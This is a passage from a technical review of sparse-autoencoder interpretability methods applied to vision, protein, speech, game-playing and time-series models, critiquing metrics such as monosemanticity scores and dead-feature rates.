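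Subtracting the average from activations can increase the number of dead features. In DINOv3 and the language model ModernBERT, a few positions have activations so extreme that they pull the average away from typical values. In one layer of DINOv3's smaller version, 58% of features were dead without centring and 92% after subtracting the average. Subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, left none dead. Simon and colleagues therefore use the geometric median by default.

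For Evo1, a DNA model, centring lowered the initial share of dead features only from 96% to 73%, and 58% were still dead after training. Evo1's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but four directions account for 99% of their variance. Features that align with those four have by far the largest scores, so the others are almost never among the top k. Early layers of DINOv3, ESM3 and some other protein models have a milder form of this problem, with 20 to 26% of features dead at the start of training even after centring.

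*Whitening* solves it by rotating the activations onto their main directions of variation and rescaling each direction to the same variance. This brought the initial share of dead features to zero in every model tested. It also changes the SAE's task, because errors in low-variance directions now count as much as errors in high-variance ones. That may help if the low-variance directions contain concepts, but it wastes features if they contain mostly noise.

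### What the dead features do to comparisons of sparsity

Text models can have dead features too. Before training, 67.5% of features were dead in one layer of ModernBERT and 32.7% in the worst layer of GPT-2, and centring the activations left none dead. For every language model on which Simon and colleagues trained SAEs, they could find settings that left no dead features, so someone working only on text could easily overlook the problem. Some researchers who built SAEs for language models had already been centring activations, but they didn't explain when it matters. The apparent difference between text and proteins came largely from not centring the activations, although nobody has yet explained why large constant coordinates are more common in some kinds of model.

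Dead features complicate the figures for how many active features each modality needs. If most of a dictionary is dead, the remaining features have to cover everything, so the SAE probably needs more of them at each position. Two other versions of ESM-2 start with more than 90% dead features in their worst layers. Liu and colleagues don't report how many features were dead in their SAEs for the largest version, so dead features could account for part of the large losses from sparsity in their tables.

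The class token in CLIP may be another example. Joseph and colleagues found that only about 5% of the features in their TopK SAEs were ever active at the second layer, compared with 98% at the last. They interpret the rise as information moving from the patches into the class token. But the class token starts as the same vector for every picture, so its early activations probably have a large mean and little spread, and features die under those conditions. Both explanations could be true, and retraining the early SAEs with centred activations would show how much each contributes.

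Evo1 illustrates why explained variance is a poor basis for comparing models. A TopK SAE's features can't have negative strengths, so the SAE would need two opposite features for each of the four main directions. Eight features, with four active at a time, could then explain 99% of the variance, which would make Evo1 the sparsest model of all by that measure. But when Simon and colleagues used learned thresholds instead of TopK, even after centring, the SAE avoided dead features on Evo1 only by activating more than 640 features per position, ten times the target.

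## One meaning per feature

People who call a feature "the dog feature" usually mean that it is monosemantic, which means it activates only on dogs. A monosemantic feature may still not be *complete*, because it is inactive on most dogs, or *exclusive*, because other features also respond to dogs.

Suppose an SAE feature responds to pictures of dogs. Its purity is the share of the pictures activating it that show a dog (its precision), and its completeness is the share of dog pictures that activate it (its recall).

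| Feature | Active, dog | Active, no dog | Dogs missed | Purity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 5 | 405 | 95% | 19% |
| B | 450 | 300 | 50 | 60% | 90% |
| C | 380 | 20 | 120 | 95% | 76% |

Almost all the pictures that activate feature A show dogs, but looking through them would not reveal the 405 dogs it misses. When feature A is inactive, the chance that a picture contains a dog falls only from 5% to 4.1%. Features A and C are both pure, so neither is exclusive, and setting A to zero would leave most of the information about dogs in place.

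Purity also depends on which concepts the researcher has labels for. A feature that is active on dogs, wolves and foxes counts as pure if there is a label for "canine", but impure if the closest label is "dog".

### The Monosemanticity Score

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. This Monosemanticity Score is computed with a second image model because nobody has labels for every concept a vision model might represent.

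1. The second model turns every test picture into a vector. The similarity s of two pictures is the cosine between their vectors.
2. The researchers rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest value across all pictures becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the result a.
3. They average the similarity over all pairs of different pictures n and m, and give each pair the weight aₙaₘ:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ.

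The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, a feature active on few pictures would score close to 0, but the paper reports scores of up to 1.00, so its scores probably come from the version above.

For example, suppose two parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and a ruler has a similarity of 0 to both. If the activations are 1 and 0.8 for the parrots and 0.1 for the ruler, the score is 0.72/0.98, or 0.73. If the ruler's activation rises to 0.8, the score drops to 0.32.

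The score measures only purity. A feature that activates on three pictures of parrots and misses a thousand others can score close to 1, and so can two features that respond to the same parrot pictures. Pach and colleagues checked for such duplicates by comparing the 16 pictures that most strongly activate each feature, across every pair of features in one SAE. Only 20 of 75 million pairs shared more than half of their combined pictures. But two features that divide parrots between them would also have different top pictures, so this result doesn't show that the features are exclusive.

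### Neurons and features in CLIP

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on a large version of CLIP, with about 20 active features per picture. They computed the score once with DINOv2 as the second model and once with a smaller version of CLIP. These are the results for CLIP's last layer and BatchTopK SAEs:

| Units scored | Average, DINOv2 | Highest, DINOv2 | Average, smaller CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
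| CLIP's neurons | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| SAE, as many features as neurons | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| SAE, 4 times as many | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| SAE, 64 times as many | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The SAE features score higher than the neurons even when the dictionary is no larger than the layer. Pach and colleagues take this as evidence that sparsity itself separates concepts. However, the best and worst neurons both score 0.01, which is odd because some neurons in a layer should surely be purer than others.

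The rescaling step explains this. An SAE feature is zero on most pictures and stays zero after rescaling. A neuron takes positive and negative values on nearly every picture, so after rescaling a typical picture is near 0.5 and a typical pair gets a weight of about 0.25. Suppose the 50 pictures that activate a neuron most, out of 50,000, all show parrots. They form only 1,225 of the 1.25 billion pairs, so they barely affect the average. The neuron would score 0.01, the average similarity of two random pictures.

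CLIP's neurons may well be polysemantic, and Pach and colleagues show one that responds strongly to both cellphones and rulers. But the gap between neurons and SAE features in the table comes largely from how often each unit is active. A fairer comparison would compute each neuron's score from only its strongest activations, keeping as many pictures as a typical SAE feature is active on.

The perfect scores in the largest dictionary call for similar caution. It has 49,152 features, of which about 22 are active per picture, so the average feature is active on only 23 of 50,000 test pictures, and many must be active on far fewer. A feature that responds to only two nearly identical pictures scores close to 1.

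Making the SAE sparser also raises the score, but the SAE then explains less of the variance in CLIP's activations. In one comparison, the average score was 0.37 with one active feature per picture and 0.07 with 50. The SAE with one active feature per picture explained 31% of the variance, compared with 75% for the one with 50.

### Dependence on the second model

Scores that use DINOv2 as the second model aren't directly comparable with scores that use CLIP, because random pictures have an average similarity of 0.01 in DINOv2 and 0.48 in the smaller CLIP. A score of 0.5 would be excellent with DINOv2 but close to random with CLIP. Expressing each average score as a share of the distance between random pictures and a perfect score makes the two easier to compare. The dictionary with four times as many features as neurons reaches 18% with DINOv2 and 25% with CLIP. A dictionary of the same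 size at layer 11, roughly halfway through the model, reaches 3% and 9%.

The features at layer 11 may be pure despite their low scores. Middle layers may represent properties such as stripes or a shade of red. A pure "stripes" feature would be active on pictures of zebras, flags and shirts, which a second model that groups pictures mainly by object would treat as dissimilar. The score can therefore miss a concept that the second model doesn't represent strongly. Using one version of CLIP to assess another could instead give impure features high scores, since both versions may group pictures in the same unusual way.

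Pach and colleagues also asked 71 people to compare features. In each of 1,000 questions, participants saw two sets of 16 pictures, each set containing the pictures that most strongly activated one unit, and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people answered each question, and the majority agreed with the score about four times out of five. Agreement was only 56%, barely better than guessing, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose above 90% for the largest differences. Agreement was similar whichever second model supplied the scores.

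This supports the score as a measure of how coherent a set of top pictures looks to people. It doesn't test the weaker activations, because people saw only the top pictures. The questions also mixed CLIP's neurons with features from several SAEs, so the agreement rates don't show how much purer people find the SAE features than the neurons.

### Checking purity with class labels

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) compared the score with a measure based on ImageNet's labels. The measure is the share of a feature's activations that come from the class that activates it most often. The paper also tested adding a penalty to TopK SAE training on the values that the TopK rule discards. Ordinary training does not directly penalize these values, so a feature can come close to being active on many pictures that have little to do with its main concept.

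The table shows their results with 32 active features per picture. The third model is a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs.

| Model | MS | MS with penalty | Class purity | Class purity with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.498 | 0.526 | 22% | 28% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 29% | 31% |
| Supervised transformer | 0.346 | 0.474 | 24% | 38% |

The penalty increased both measures for all three models and barely changed the reconstruction error. Some of the impurity in ordinary SAEs therefore comes from how researchers train them rather than from the vision models.

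But the two measures rank the models differently. The supervised transformer has the lowest Monosemanticity Score but higher class purity than CLIP. When Jacquier and colleagues gave stronger activations more weight, purity rose for all three models, reaching 29% for CLIP and 42% for the supervised transformer. Showing only the images that activate a feature most strongly therefore makes a typical feature look purer than it is.

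Class purities of 20 to 30% are low because the average feature is active on more pictures than a class contains. The SAEs have 8,192 features, so with 32 active per picture, the average feature is active on about 195 of the 50,000 validation pictures. Each class has only 50 of those pictures, so a feature of average frequency can't have a class purity above 26%, even if it has one clear meaning such as "striped". Doubling the number of active features halves this limit, and the supervised transformer's class purity did fall by about half with each doubling, from 24% to 13% to 6.5%. Much of this fall would occur even if every feature had one meaning.

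### Features that cover a whole category

Completeness is harder to measure than purity because it requires a list of everything a feature should respond to. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, took such lists from WordNet, a database that arranges ImageNet's classes into a tree of broader categories. For each feature, they found the smallest category containing all the classes that activate it. *Ontological coverage* is the share of that category's classes that activate the feature, so a feature activated by three of a category's four classes has 75% coverage.

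Across all 40 layers of a large DINOv2, only 0.12% of SAE features (593 of 491,520) had coverage above 75%, but this was about a hundred times the rate for random directions (6 of 491,520). None of the 61,440 neurons had coverage that high. The SAE features with full coverage included ones for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays.

That figure understates how many features are complete. If a feature responds to every class of whale and one class of teapot, the smallest WordNet category containing them all is very large, so the feature's coverage is low. WordNet also has no category for red or blurred things. However, coverage counts classes rather than pictures, so a feature could have full coverage of whales and still miss most photographs of them.

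### "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2

Fel and colleagues found a kind of feature in DINOv2 whose meaning is easy to get wrong. They ranked features by how much each contributes to a linear ImageNet classifier. For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the top three features was active across much of the picture but not on the animal. They call these "Elsewhere" features.

| Picture | Patch | "Elsewhere" feature for rabbits |
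|---|---|---|
| Contains a rabbit | On the rabbit | Inactive |
| Contains a rabbit | Away from the rabbit | Active |
| Contains no rabbit | Anywhere | Inactive |

The pictures that activate this feature most strongly would all show rabbits, and most people would label it "rabbit". That label describes whole pictures nearly perfectly, and would presumably score well on them, but none of the active patches shows a rabbit. The feature still depends on the animal, since it disappeared when Fel and colleagues masked the rabbit and left the background alone. A heatmap of the active patches is therefore misleading in a different way, because it highlights the surroundings and suggests that the feature represents grass, or that the classifier recognises rabbits by their background.

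One DINOv2 feature is best described as "this picture contains a rabbit, but not here". Everything that activates the feature fits that description, so it counts as monosemantic, although few people looking for concepts would think of this one. Fel and colleagues take features like this as a sign that DINOv2 has learned a loose form of spatial logic with something like negation.

The SAE itself could also have produced the negation. Suppose DINOv2 adds a vector (1, 0), meaning "rabbit in this picture", to every patch of a rabbit picture, and adds (0, 1), meaning "rabbit here", to patches on the rabbit. Patches away from the rabbit then have the activation (1, 0), and patches on it have (1, 1). A dictionary with the model's own two directions needs two features for a patch on the rabbit. A dictionary with (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) needs only one feature for either kind of patch, so an SAE trained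 to use few features will tend to learn it. Its (1, 0) feature then fires only on patches away from the rabbit.

A patch on the rabbit scores 1 for the first direction and 1.41 for the second. If the TopK rule allows only one active feature, it keeps the second. The first feature is then active everywhere except on the rabbit, although the model in this example never computed "not here".

The masking experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, since both predict that the feature disappears when the animal is masked. A linear probe might distinguish between them. A researcher could train the probe to detect rabbit pictures using only patches away from the rabbit, then test it on patches on the rabbit. If it still works there, DINOv2 probably represents "rabbit in this picture" at every patch, and the exception comes from the SAE.

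### Erasing the letter "A"

Erasing a concept from speech tests completeness and exclusiveness more than purity. If a single feature carried all the information about a spoken "A", removing that feature would erase the vowel. Aparin and colleagues tried this on recordings of five speakers saying the letters of the alphabet. They ranked features by how well each one distinguishes "A" from the other vowels, then removed them in that order. A classifier lost almost all ability to recognise "A" only after they had removed 1,152 of the 6,144 features, or 19%. For accents, they had to remove about 2,000. They write that removing tens of features is enough to erase notions such as gender or occupation from language models.

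Aparin and colleagues think the difference arises because an accent affects vowels, consonants, rhythm and intonation, so the model would have to represent it through many separate cues. They also think that speech models store information redundantly.

This is plausible for accents but less obvious for a single vowel. *Feature splitting*, in which an SAE divides one concept among many narrow features, could also produce a large number. A vowel sounds different depending on the speaker, the pitch and the point in the sound, so an SAE could cover these variations with many features, as it does with points on a circle. Aparin and colleagues' own results provide some evidence for this. Many of the features that correlate with listeners' brain activity respond mainly to one vowel, but not to every instance of it.

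Recognition of the other vowels remained good until Aparin and colleagues had removed more than 27% of the features, so at least some of the features removed earlier were specific to "A". But splitting can't easily account for all 1,152 features, which make up 19% of the dictionary. Even if the SAE divided its entire dictionary equally among the five vowel letters, each would get only about 1,229 features, and the dictionary also has to cover consonants, music and environmental noise. A large part of these 1,152 features must therefore represent other things that differ between "A" and the other vowels in these recordings.

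A badly fitted dictionary seems a less likely explanation. Classifiers worked as well on the rebuilt activations as on the originals, and sometimes better. Fewer than 5% of the features in the last layers were near-duplicates of another. The low duplicate rate doesn't rule out splitting, because features that cover different instances of a vowel are active at different times and wouldn't count as duplicates.

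The way Aparin and colleagues measured erasure also inflates the feature counts. In the accent experiment, they trained a new classifier on the activations rebuilt without the removed features, so it could use any trace left in the others. If 200 features each carry the same information, a classifier can read it from one of them, but a researcher has to remove all 200 to erase it. Their results show this asymmetry for tasks with two classes, such as the speaker's gender, where between 10 and 150 features provided most of the information. Ranking features one at a time raises the counts further because it ignores the overlap between the next feature and those already removed. The counts are therefore upper limits, and a better selection might erase "A" with far fewer features.

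Repeating the experiment with dictionaries of several sizes would help distinguish between the explanations. Splitting should produce more features for "A" as the dictionary grows, while the number of cues that make up an accent depends on the speech model.

The comparison with text may also be too favourable to text. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) selected the 80 units (neurons or SAE features) in the language model Gemma 2 that were most active for each of four parts of speech. About 38% of the selected neurons were common to all four, compared with 18% of the selected features from an SAE with about 16,000 features. A larger SAE had less overlap. So SAE features are more exclusive than neurons in text too, but many of the most active ones still respond to several concepts.

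Fereidouni and colleagues then tried to erase one concept at a time from two language models while leaving the others intact. When they set the most active units to zero, SAE features were more selective than neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons. They had much more success when they weakened a unit according to how typical its current strength was of the target concept. With this method, SAE features were more selective in 38 of 40 comparisons. For instance, a feature may have a strength of around 5 for sports news and around 2 for business news. Its strength distinguishes the two meanings, but setting it to zero removes both. Aparin and colleagues removed whole features in their work on speech, so they may also have removed meanings other than the one they targeted.

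### Path channels in a Sokoban agent

The Sokoban agent whose plans a linear probe can read has neurons that often represent a single concept more purely than SAE features do. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined all 96 channels of the agent's memory. A channel is a single neuron that the network computes at every square of the board, so its values form a map.

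| What the channel represents | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future moves of a box in one direction | 20 |
| Future moves of the agent in one direction | 10 |
| Future moves in several directions | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| Locations of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Nothing that the researchers could identify | 21 |

The first three groups are the *path channels*. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent plans to push a box to the right from that square. A researcher can read the plan by looking at the maps, without training a probe.

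The network builds the plan with small filters that combine each square with its neighbours. Some filters detect boxes and targets and start paths by activating a few squares next to them. Others extend these paths one square at a time, which explains why the probes showed paths growing from both ends. A path can turn by passing from one direction's channel to another's, but the filters for going straight are stronger, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and delete it if it leads to a dead end. When two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

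Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network keeps the later move in a separate long-term channel, where the earlier move can't suppress it, and transfers it to a short-term channel once the first box has passed. This is one reason the agent has 20 box channels for only four directions. Many of the channels are monosemantic, but more than one channel can represent the same direction.

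Taufeeque and colleagues tested these labels by clearing what the channels had stored from the previous step. Clearing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37 channels. Clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing the box channels redirected the agent in 86% of attempts, compared with 83% for the box probe. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements worked in 53% of attempts, compared with 21% for the probe. The researchers suggest that the probes also gave weight to channels that correlate with the plan without affecting it.

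In their earlier study of the same network, Taufeeque and colleagues had trained TopK SAEs on the 32 numbers at each square. The SAEs didn't improve on the channels. For the agent's next move, the best SAE features had F1 scores 5.9 points lower on average than the best channels. The features for targets and solved boxes were about as good as the channels. The results for "the agent moves left next" show where an SAE can lose ground:

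| Detector for "left" | Purity | Completeness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 85.5% | 84.6% | 85.1 |
| SAE feature | 96.1% | 63.2% | 76.2 |
| Linear probe | 83.5% | 86.6% | 85.0 |

The SAE feature is the purest of the three detectors, and a gallery of its activations would look excellent, but the feature misses more than a third of the moves to the left. The TopK rule may drop it when other features at the same square are stronger, or another feature may cover some of the moves it misses.

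The agent's neurons are probably so readable because of its design. Its memory cells multiply and limit each channel separately, which favors storing different quantities in different channels and leaves little for an SAE to separate. Every interpretable SAE feature that the researchers identified already had a matching channel, so the SAEs added nothing to what they could read from the channels.

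## Where in the input a concept sits

The training loss of a standard SAE is a sum of separate terms, one per position, so shuffling the positions doesn't change it and nothing in training links a feature's strength at one position to its strength at the next. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that this amounts to assuming that concepts at different positions are independent, and that the typical number of active concepts is the same at the end of a sequence as at the start.

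Both assumptions are false even for text. In two language models, the activations at the previous 500 positions accounted for up to 80% of the variance at the next one, and activations took up more dimensions as a passage went on. But treating word pieces separately often works reasonably well. Many word pieces have a meaning of their own, and a language model predicts the next word piece from a single position, so attention copies the relevant context there. This means an SAE that receives one position at a time can find a feature for "legal text".

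Training does less to make each position informative on its own in other models than in language models. CLIP's training objective uses only the vector for the whole image, so the activation at a patch doesn't have to describe that patch. A frame of speech in Aparin and colleagues' data lasts 20 milliseconds. Some properties of a protein belong to two residues at once.

### Patches that respond to something elsewhere

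People usually interpret a vision feature by highlighting the patches where it is most active. This can mislead, as the "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2 show. Han, Kim and Kwak found similar cases in CLIP (*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, 2025). In one picture, the most active patch of a feature they call "Despair" is bare floor, but the activation there depends on spilled pills in another part of the picture. They report that the feature is active only when pills appear with a frowning face.

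Their method, CaFE, works backwards from the feature to the picture:

1. Choose a picture and a patch where the feature is active, and take the feature's strength there as the number to explain.
2. Divide this number among the inputs to the SAE's encoder, then among the activations in the layer below, and so on down to the image patches. In attention layers, the division follows how much each position contributed.
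3. The resulting map of shares is the feature's *effective receptive field* for that picture.

Han and colleagues tested the maps by pasting patches back into a blank image, starting with those that had the largest shares. The feature's strength recovered faster than when they started with the patches where the feature was most active. This is good evidence that the maps find patches that can activate the feature, although a mostly blank image is unlike the images CLIP normally receives.

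The same researchers' follow-up, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), describes the maps as "attributional" rather than causal. That seems right, since dividing up a number doesn't change anything in the model. In one example, the most active patches for a "three" feature look arbitrary, but the maps highlight three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. The method also works for features of the class token, which has no patch to highlight.

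Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features at each layer by hand. Features whose active patches didn't match their maps were rare before layer 9 but made up about 14% of the sample at layer 22. With only 100 features sampled, the true share at that layer could be from about 9% to 22%, and they acknowledge that their judgements were subjective.

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, replaced the inspection with an automatic test. They cropped each picture twice, shifting the second crop one patch across and one down. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, so a feature that describes a patch should stay on it. They measured how far each feature's activation moved across the shared patches and called a feature global if its activation moved more than a set distance.

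| Version of CLIP | Features | Global features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 24,576 | 7,247 | 29% |
| Large | 32,768 | 4,881 | 15% |
| Large, higher resolution | 32,768 | 10,445 | 32% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable because Ro and colleagues chose a different cutoff for each model. The test shows that a feature's location depends on context, but not which patches it depends on.

The global features were active mainly on a few patches with unusually large activations. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) calls these patches "rogue tokens". They lie on nearly uniform parts of a picture but carry information about the whole of it. A vision transformer can apparently use a patch of sky, for example, to store this information, and a shift of one patch is enough to change which patches it uses. The usual remedy is to train the model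 with extra positions, called registers, to hold the information instead, though they may not be sufficient in larger models.

Ro and colleagues tested what the global and local features contribute by removing each group in turn and training a linear probe on what remained. For labelling the objects in a scene, the probe's score on the base model was 25.9 with nothing removed, 26.0 without the global features and 11.7 without the local ones. For classifying whole pictures on the higher-resolution model, removing the local features raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%, so the rest of the activation must contain a good deal of information about the whole picture. The same split between local and global features appeared in DINOv2 and two other vision transformers.

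In cases like "three", CLIP has the concept and the SAE has a feature for it. The error comes from assuming that the concept is where the feature is active.

### Properties that last a whole recording

A speech sound lasts a few frames, but a breathy voice can last an entire recording. Suppose breathiness shifts every frame by 0.2 along some direction, and the rest of the speech causes variation along that direction with a standard deviation of 1. An SAE with few active features would probably not represent such a weak signal at any single frame. Averaging over 400 independent frames reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, which makes the shift easy to detect. A real recording would need more frames because neighbouring frames resemble each other. But averaging over 400 frames also reduces the signal from a sound that lasts five frames to an eightieth of its strength.

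In *From Black Box to Biomarker*, Plantinga, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on one vector per recording to explain a system that detects Parkinson's disease from people's descriptions of a picture. They used data from 208 patients and 52 healthy controls. The system runs Whisper on each recording, then averages the frames using learned weights. The SAE comes after this step and has only 64 features, because the dataset is small and the researchers saw no benefit from more. Unlike in a standard SAE, one part of the encoder decides whether a feature is active and another computes its value, which can be negative.

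When Plantinga and colleagues replaced the averaged vector with the SAE's reconstruction, the system's F1 score fell by less than two percentage points. The features correlated most strongly with spectral flux, which measures how much the sound changes from one frame to the next. Patients tend to articulate less sharply, which lowers spectral flux. The system also learned to give the most weight to quiet stretches, including pauses and weak or breathy speech.

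This SAE can find only information that remains after the averaging. The system learned its averaging weights to detect Parkinson's disease, so if the SAE has no feature for some vowel, we can't infer whether Whisper represents that vowel. We also can't tell from the SAE's features when in the recording something happened, although the averaging weights give some indication.

Averaging can help linear probes too. *AURA* (2026) describes a system that locates sounds. Probes identified a sound's direction with 43.4% accuracy from individual frames and at least 50.3% from vectors that summarised the clip. The best result, 53.6%, came from summarising windows of four frames and then averaging the windows.

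The right unit also depends on what the researcher wants to do. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains on separate frames to explore steering a speaker's apparent age, gender and accent. An earlier study of accent under the same title used one vector per utterance. The later work presumably uses frames because a codec turns individual frames back into sound, so changing the sound requires editing them.

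### Pairs of residues

Boltz-2 is a *co-folding* model, which predicts the joint three-dimensional structure of a protein and the molecules bound to it. It computes a vector of 384 numbers for each residue and another of 128 numbers for every ordered pair of residues, so a protein with 500 residues has 250,000 pair vectors. A standard SAE could process each pair vector separately, but a researcher would then have 250,000 sets of active features to read for one protein, with nothing to connect them to the features of the residues.

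Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, use a single set of features per residue to rebuild both kinds of vector.

1. They arrange the pair vectors in a table with one row and one column per residue. A singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in the table, gives each residue 64 numbers for its role as a row and 64 for its role as a column.
2. They join these 128 numbers to the residue's own 384 and feed the result to an SAE with 16,384 features.
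3. One decoder rebuilds the residue's vector from its features h. To rebuild the vector for residues i and j, two further decoders each contribute a part:

ẑᵢⱼ = D_row hᵢ + D_col hⱼ + b.

Some of the features match known biology closely. One activates on disulfide bonds, which link two residues that may be far apart in the chain (F1 of 0.79). Another activates on the active site of HIV-1 protease, which two copies of the protein form together (F1 of 0.93). In the better of the two layers tested, 29% of the annotated concepts had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5, compared with 0.8% for ESM-2's neurons.

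That comparison doesn't show that the pair vectors helped, because it changes the model as well as the tool and compares SAE features with neurons. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary SAE trained on Boltz-2's residue vectors alone. It would miss anything stored only in the pair vectors. But Boltz-2 uses the pair vectors to adjust attention between residues, so the residue vectors probably contain some of the same information.

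PairSAE also can't represent some patterns of bonding between residues. Suppose residue A bonds with C and B bonds with D, and one number in each pair vector should be 1 for bonded pairs and 0 for all others. PairSAE can only rebuild this number by adding a row part r and a column part c (the offset doesn't change the argument).

- The two bonded pairs require r_A + c_C = 1 and r_B + c_D = 1, which add up to 2.
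- The pairs A–D and B–C should both be 0, but they use the same four terms, so they also add up to 2.

The best compromise is 0.5 for all four pairs. The same obstacle kept linear probes from reading disc colour in Othello. PairSAE's decoder can express that a residue takes part in a bond, but not which partner it bonds with. The partner's identity is the main information a pair vector can add to a residue vector.

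Migliorini and colleagues compute the decomposition separately for each structure, and the signs of its patterns are arbitrary. So the fifth role number in one protein may not mean the same thing as the fifth in another, which makes it harder for the SAE to learn features that apply to both.

A linear formula using 291 of PairSAE's features can also estimate Boltz-2's prediction of how tightly a molecule binds, with an r² of 0.53 on new structures. At each layer, most of the ten features with the greatest influence were active on the bound molecule. Few annotations exist for these molecules, so Migliorini and colleagues couldn't say what those features represent.

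### Time series with built-in continuity

In a time series, a trend usually continues from one segment to the next, but a standard SAE may represent it with different features in each segment. Liu and Xie designed TSAE to discourage this by adding three mechanisms to a standard SAE.

*Shared and private dictionaries.* TSAE rebuilds each activation from two dictionaries, one shared by all variables and a smaller one specific to the activation's variable. A steep rise can look much the same in any variable, so a shared feature can represent it, while a pattern found in only one variable can have a private feature. Training encourages this division but doesn't guarantee it.

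A gate g determines whether each feature is active, and a separate formula m gives its strength, so z = m(h) if g(h) > 0 and z = 0 otherwise. In older SAEs, the sparsity penalty shrinks the strengths. Applying the penalty to the gate should prevent this.

A conditional smoothness penalty adds w‖z₂ − z₁‖₁ to the loss for each pair of neighbouring segments. Here ‖z₂ − z₁‖₁ is the total change in feature strengths, and the weight w is exp(−d²/2), where d is the typical difference between the two raw segments after normalisation. The weight is 1 for identical segments, 0.61 at d = 1 and 0.01 at d = 3, so the features can change almost freely when the signal jumps.

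Liu and Xie compared TSAE with four other SAEs on PatchTST, using three datasets of electricity-transformer readings, at a similar number of active features. Each cell gives TSAE's result, then the best result among the other four.

| Measure | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast-reconstruction error (×1,000, lower is better) | 5.10 / 5.33 | 2.70 / 3.66 | 5.00 / 5.50 |
| Rate of feature switching (lower is better) | 0.073 / 0.143 | 0.050 / 0.055 | 0.047 / 0.083 |
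| Selectivity (higher is better) | 0.639 / 0.612 | 0.327 / 0.335 | 0.615 / 0.638 |
| Correlation with signal properties (higher is better) | 0.541 / 0.653 | 0.571 / 0.752 | 0.571 / 0.598 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.624 / 0.567 | 0.595 / 0.520 | 0.673 / 0.608 |
| Dead features | 8.0% / 0% | 4.3% / 2.5% | 3.1% / 0% |

The forecast-reconstruction error measures how much PatchTST's forecast changes when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. TSAE lowered it by 4.3%, 26.4% and 9.1% relative to the next-best SAE. However, TSAE's training ends with a short stage that directly penalises changes in the forecast, and the other four SAEs had no such stage. Its private dictionaries also give it more directions in total, so the gains can't all be credited to the three mechanisms. On DLinear, a much simpler forecaster, an ordinary gated SAE had a lower error than TSAE (6.88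 against 7.91).

The older SAE with a plain sparsity penalty had a lower calibration error than the SAE that separates detection from magnitude, both on all three datasets and on a fourth with weather data. The separation was meant to avoid the older SAE's shrinkage and so make a feature's strength follow measurable properties of the signal, such as slope or volatility. The gap is clearly larger than the variation between training runs only on the weather data.

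Removing the smoothness penalty raised the rate of switching on ETTh1 only from 0.086 to 0.091, while removing the private dictionaries raised it to 0.145.

### When the tool supplies the structure

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, build much more structure into their sparse autoencoder (SAE). They study models that predict outcomes such as death or readmission from the first 48 hours of intensive-care records, with about 135 variables per patient. Each SAE feature has a short list of variables and up to four bell-shaped time windows, called "islands". The feature's strength fades to zero outside these windows. The SAE learns the lists, and it sets the windows' centres and widths for each patient. A penalty also encourages each feature to draw its variables from one clinical system, such as the heart or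 the kidneys.

For four of the five models tested, explanations based on these features were better than existing methods at identifying the inputs that mattered most to the prediction. The exception was STraTS, which mixes information from different variables in a way that doesn't suit features that each involve only a few variables. It may well represent the same clinical concepts in a form that this SAE can't express.

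Yeo and colleagues then removed parts of the design. Without the short lists of variables, the explanations lost 58% to 75% of their score. Removing the time windows and the grouping by clinical system hardly affected the score, but the share of features that kept to one system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%. The features therefore look clinically coherent largely because of the SAE's design, though a doctor who saw only the finished dictionary could easily attribute this to the model. The structure may still be useful, because it makes the features easier to read with little loss of accuracy.

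Order-aware SAEs for text show more clearly how much an SAE's design can affect which features it finds. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that ordinary SAEs find so many features for particular words because they ignore word order, not because language models lack broader concepts. They trained a fifth of their SAE's features to have similar strengths at neighbouring words, and these features captured the topic of a passage much better than ordinary ones.

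Matching each word instead with a randomly chosen earlier one made probes on the features 11 points better at identifying which passage a word came from and 10 points worse at identifying its part of speech. The SAE explained the same share of the variance either way, so reconstruction error couldn't show which set of features was closer to the language model's own concepts.

Lubana and colleagues' alternative splits each activation into a part that earlier positions can predict and a part that is new, and requires only the new part to be sparse. It makes a different assumption from an ordinary SAE, which assumes independence.

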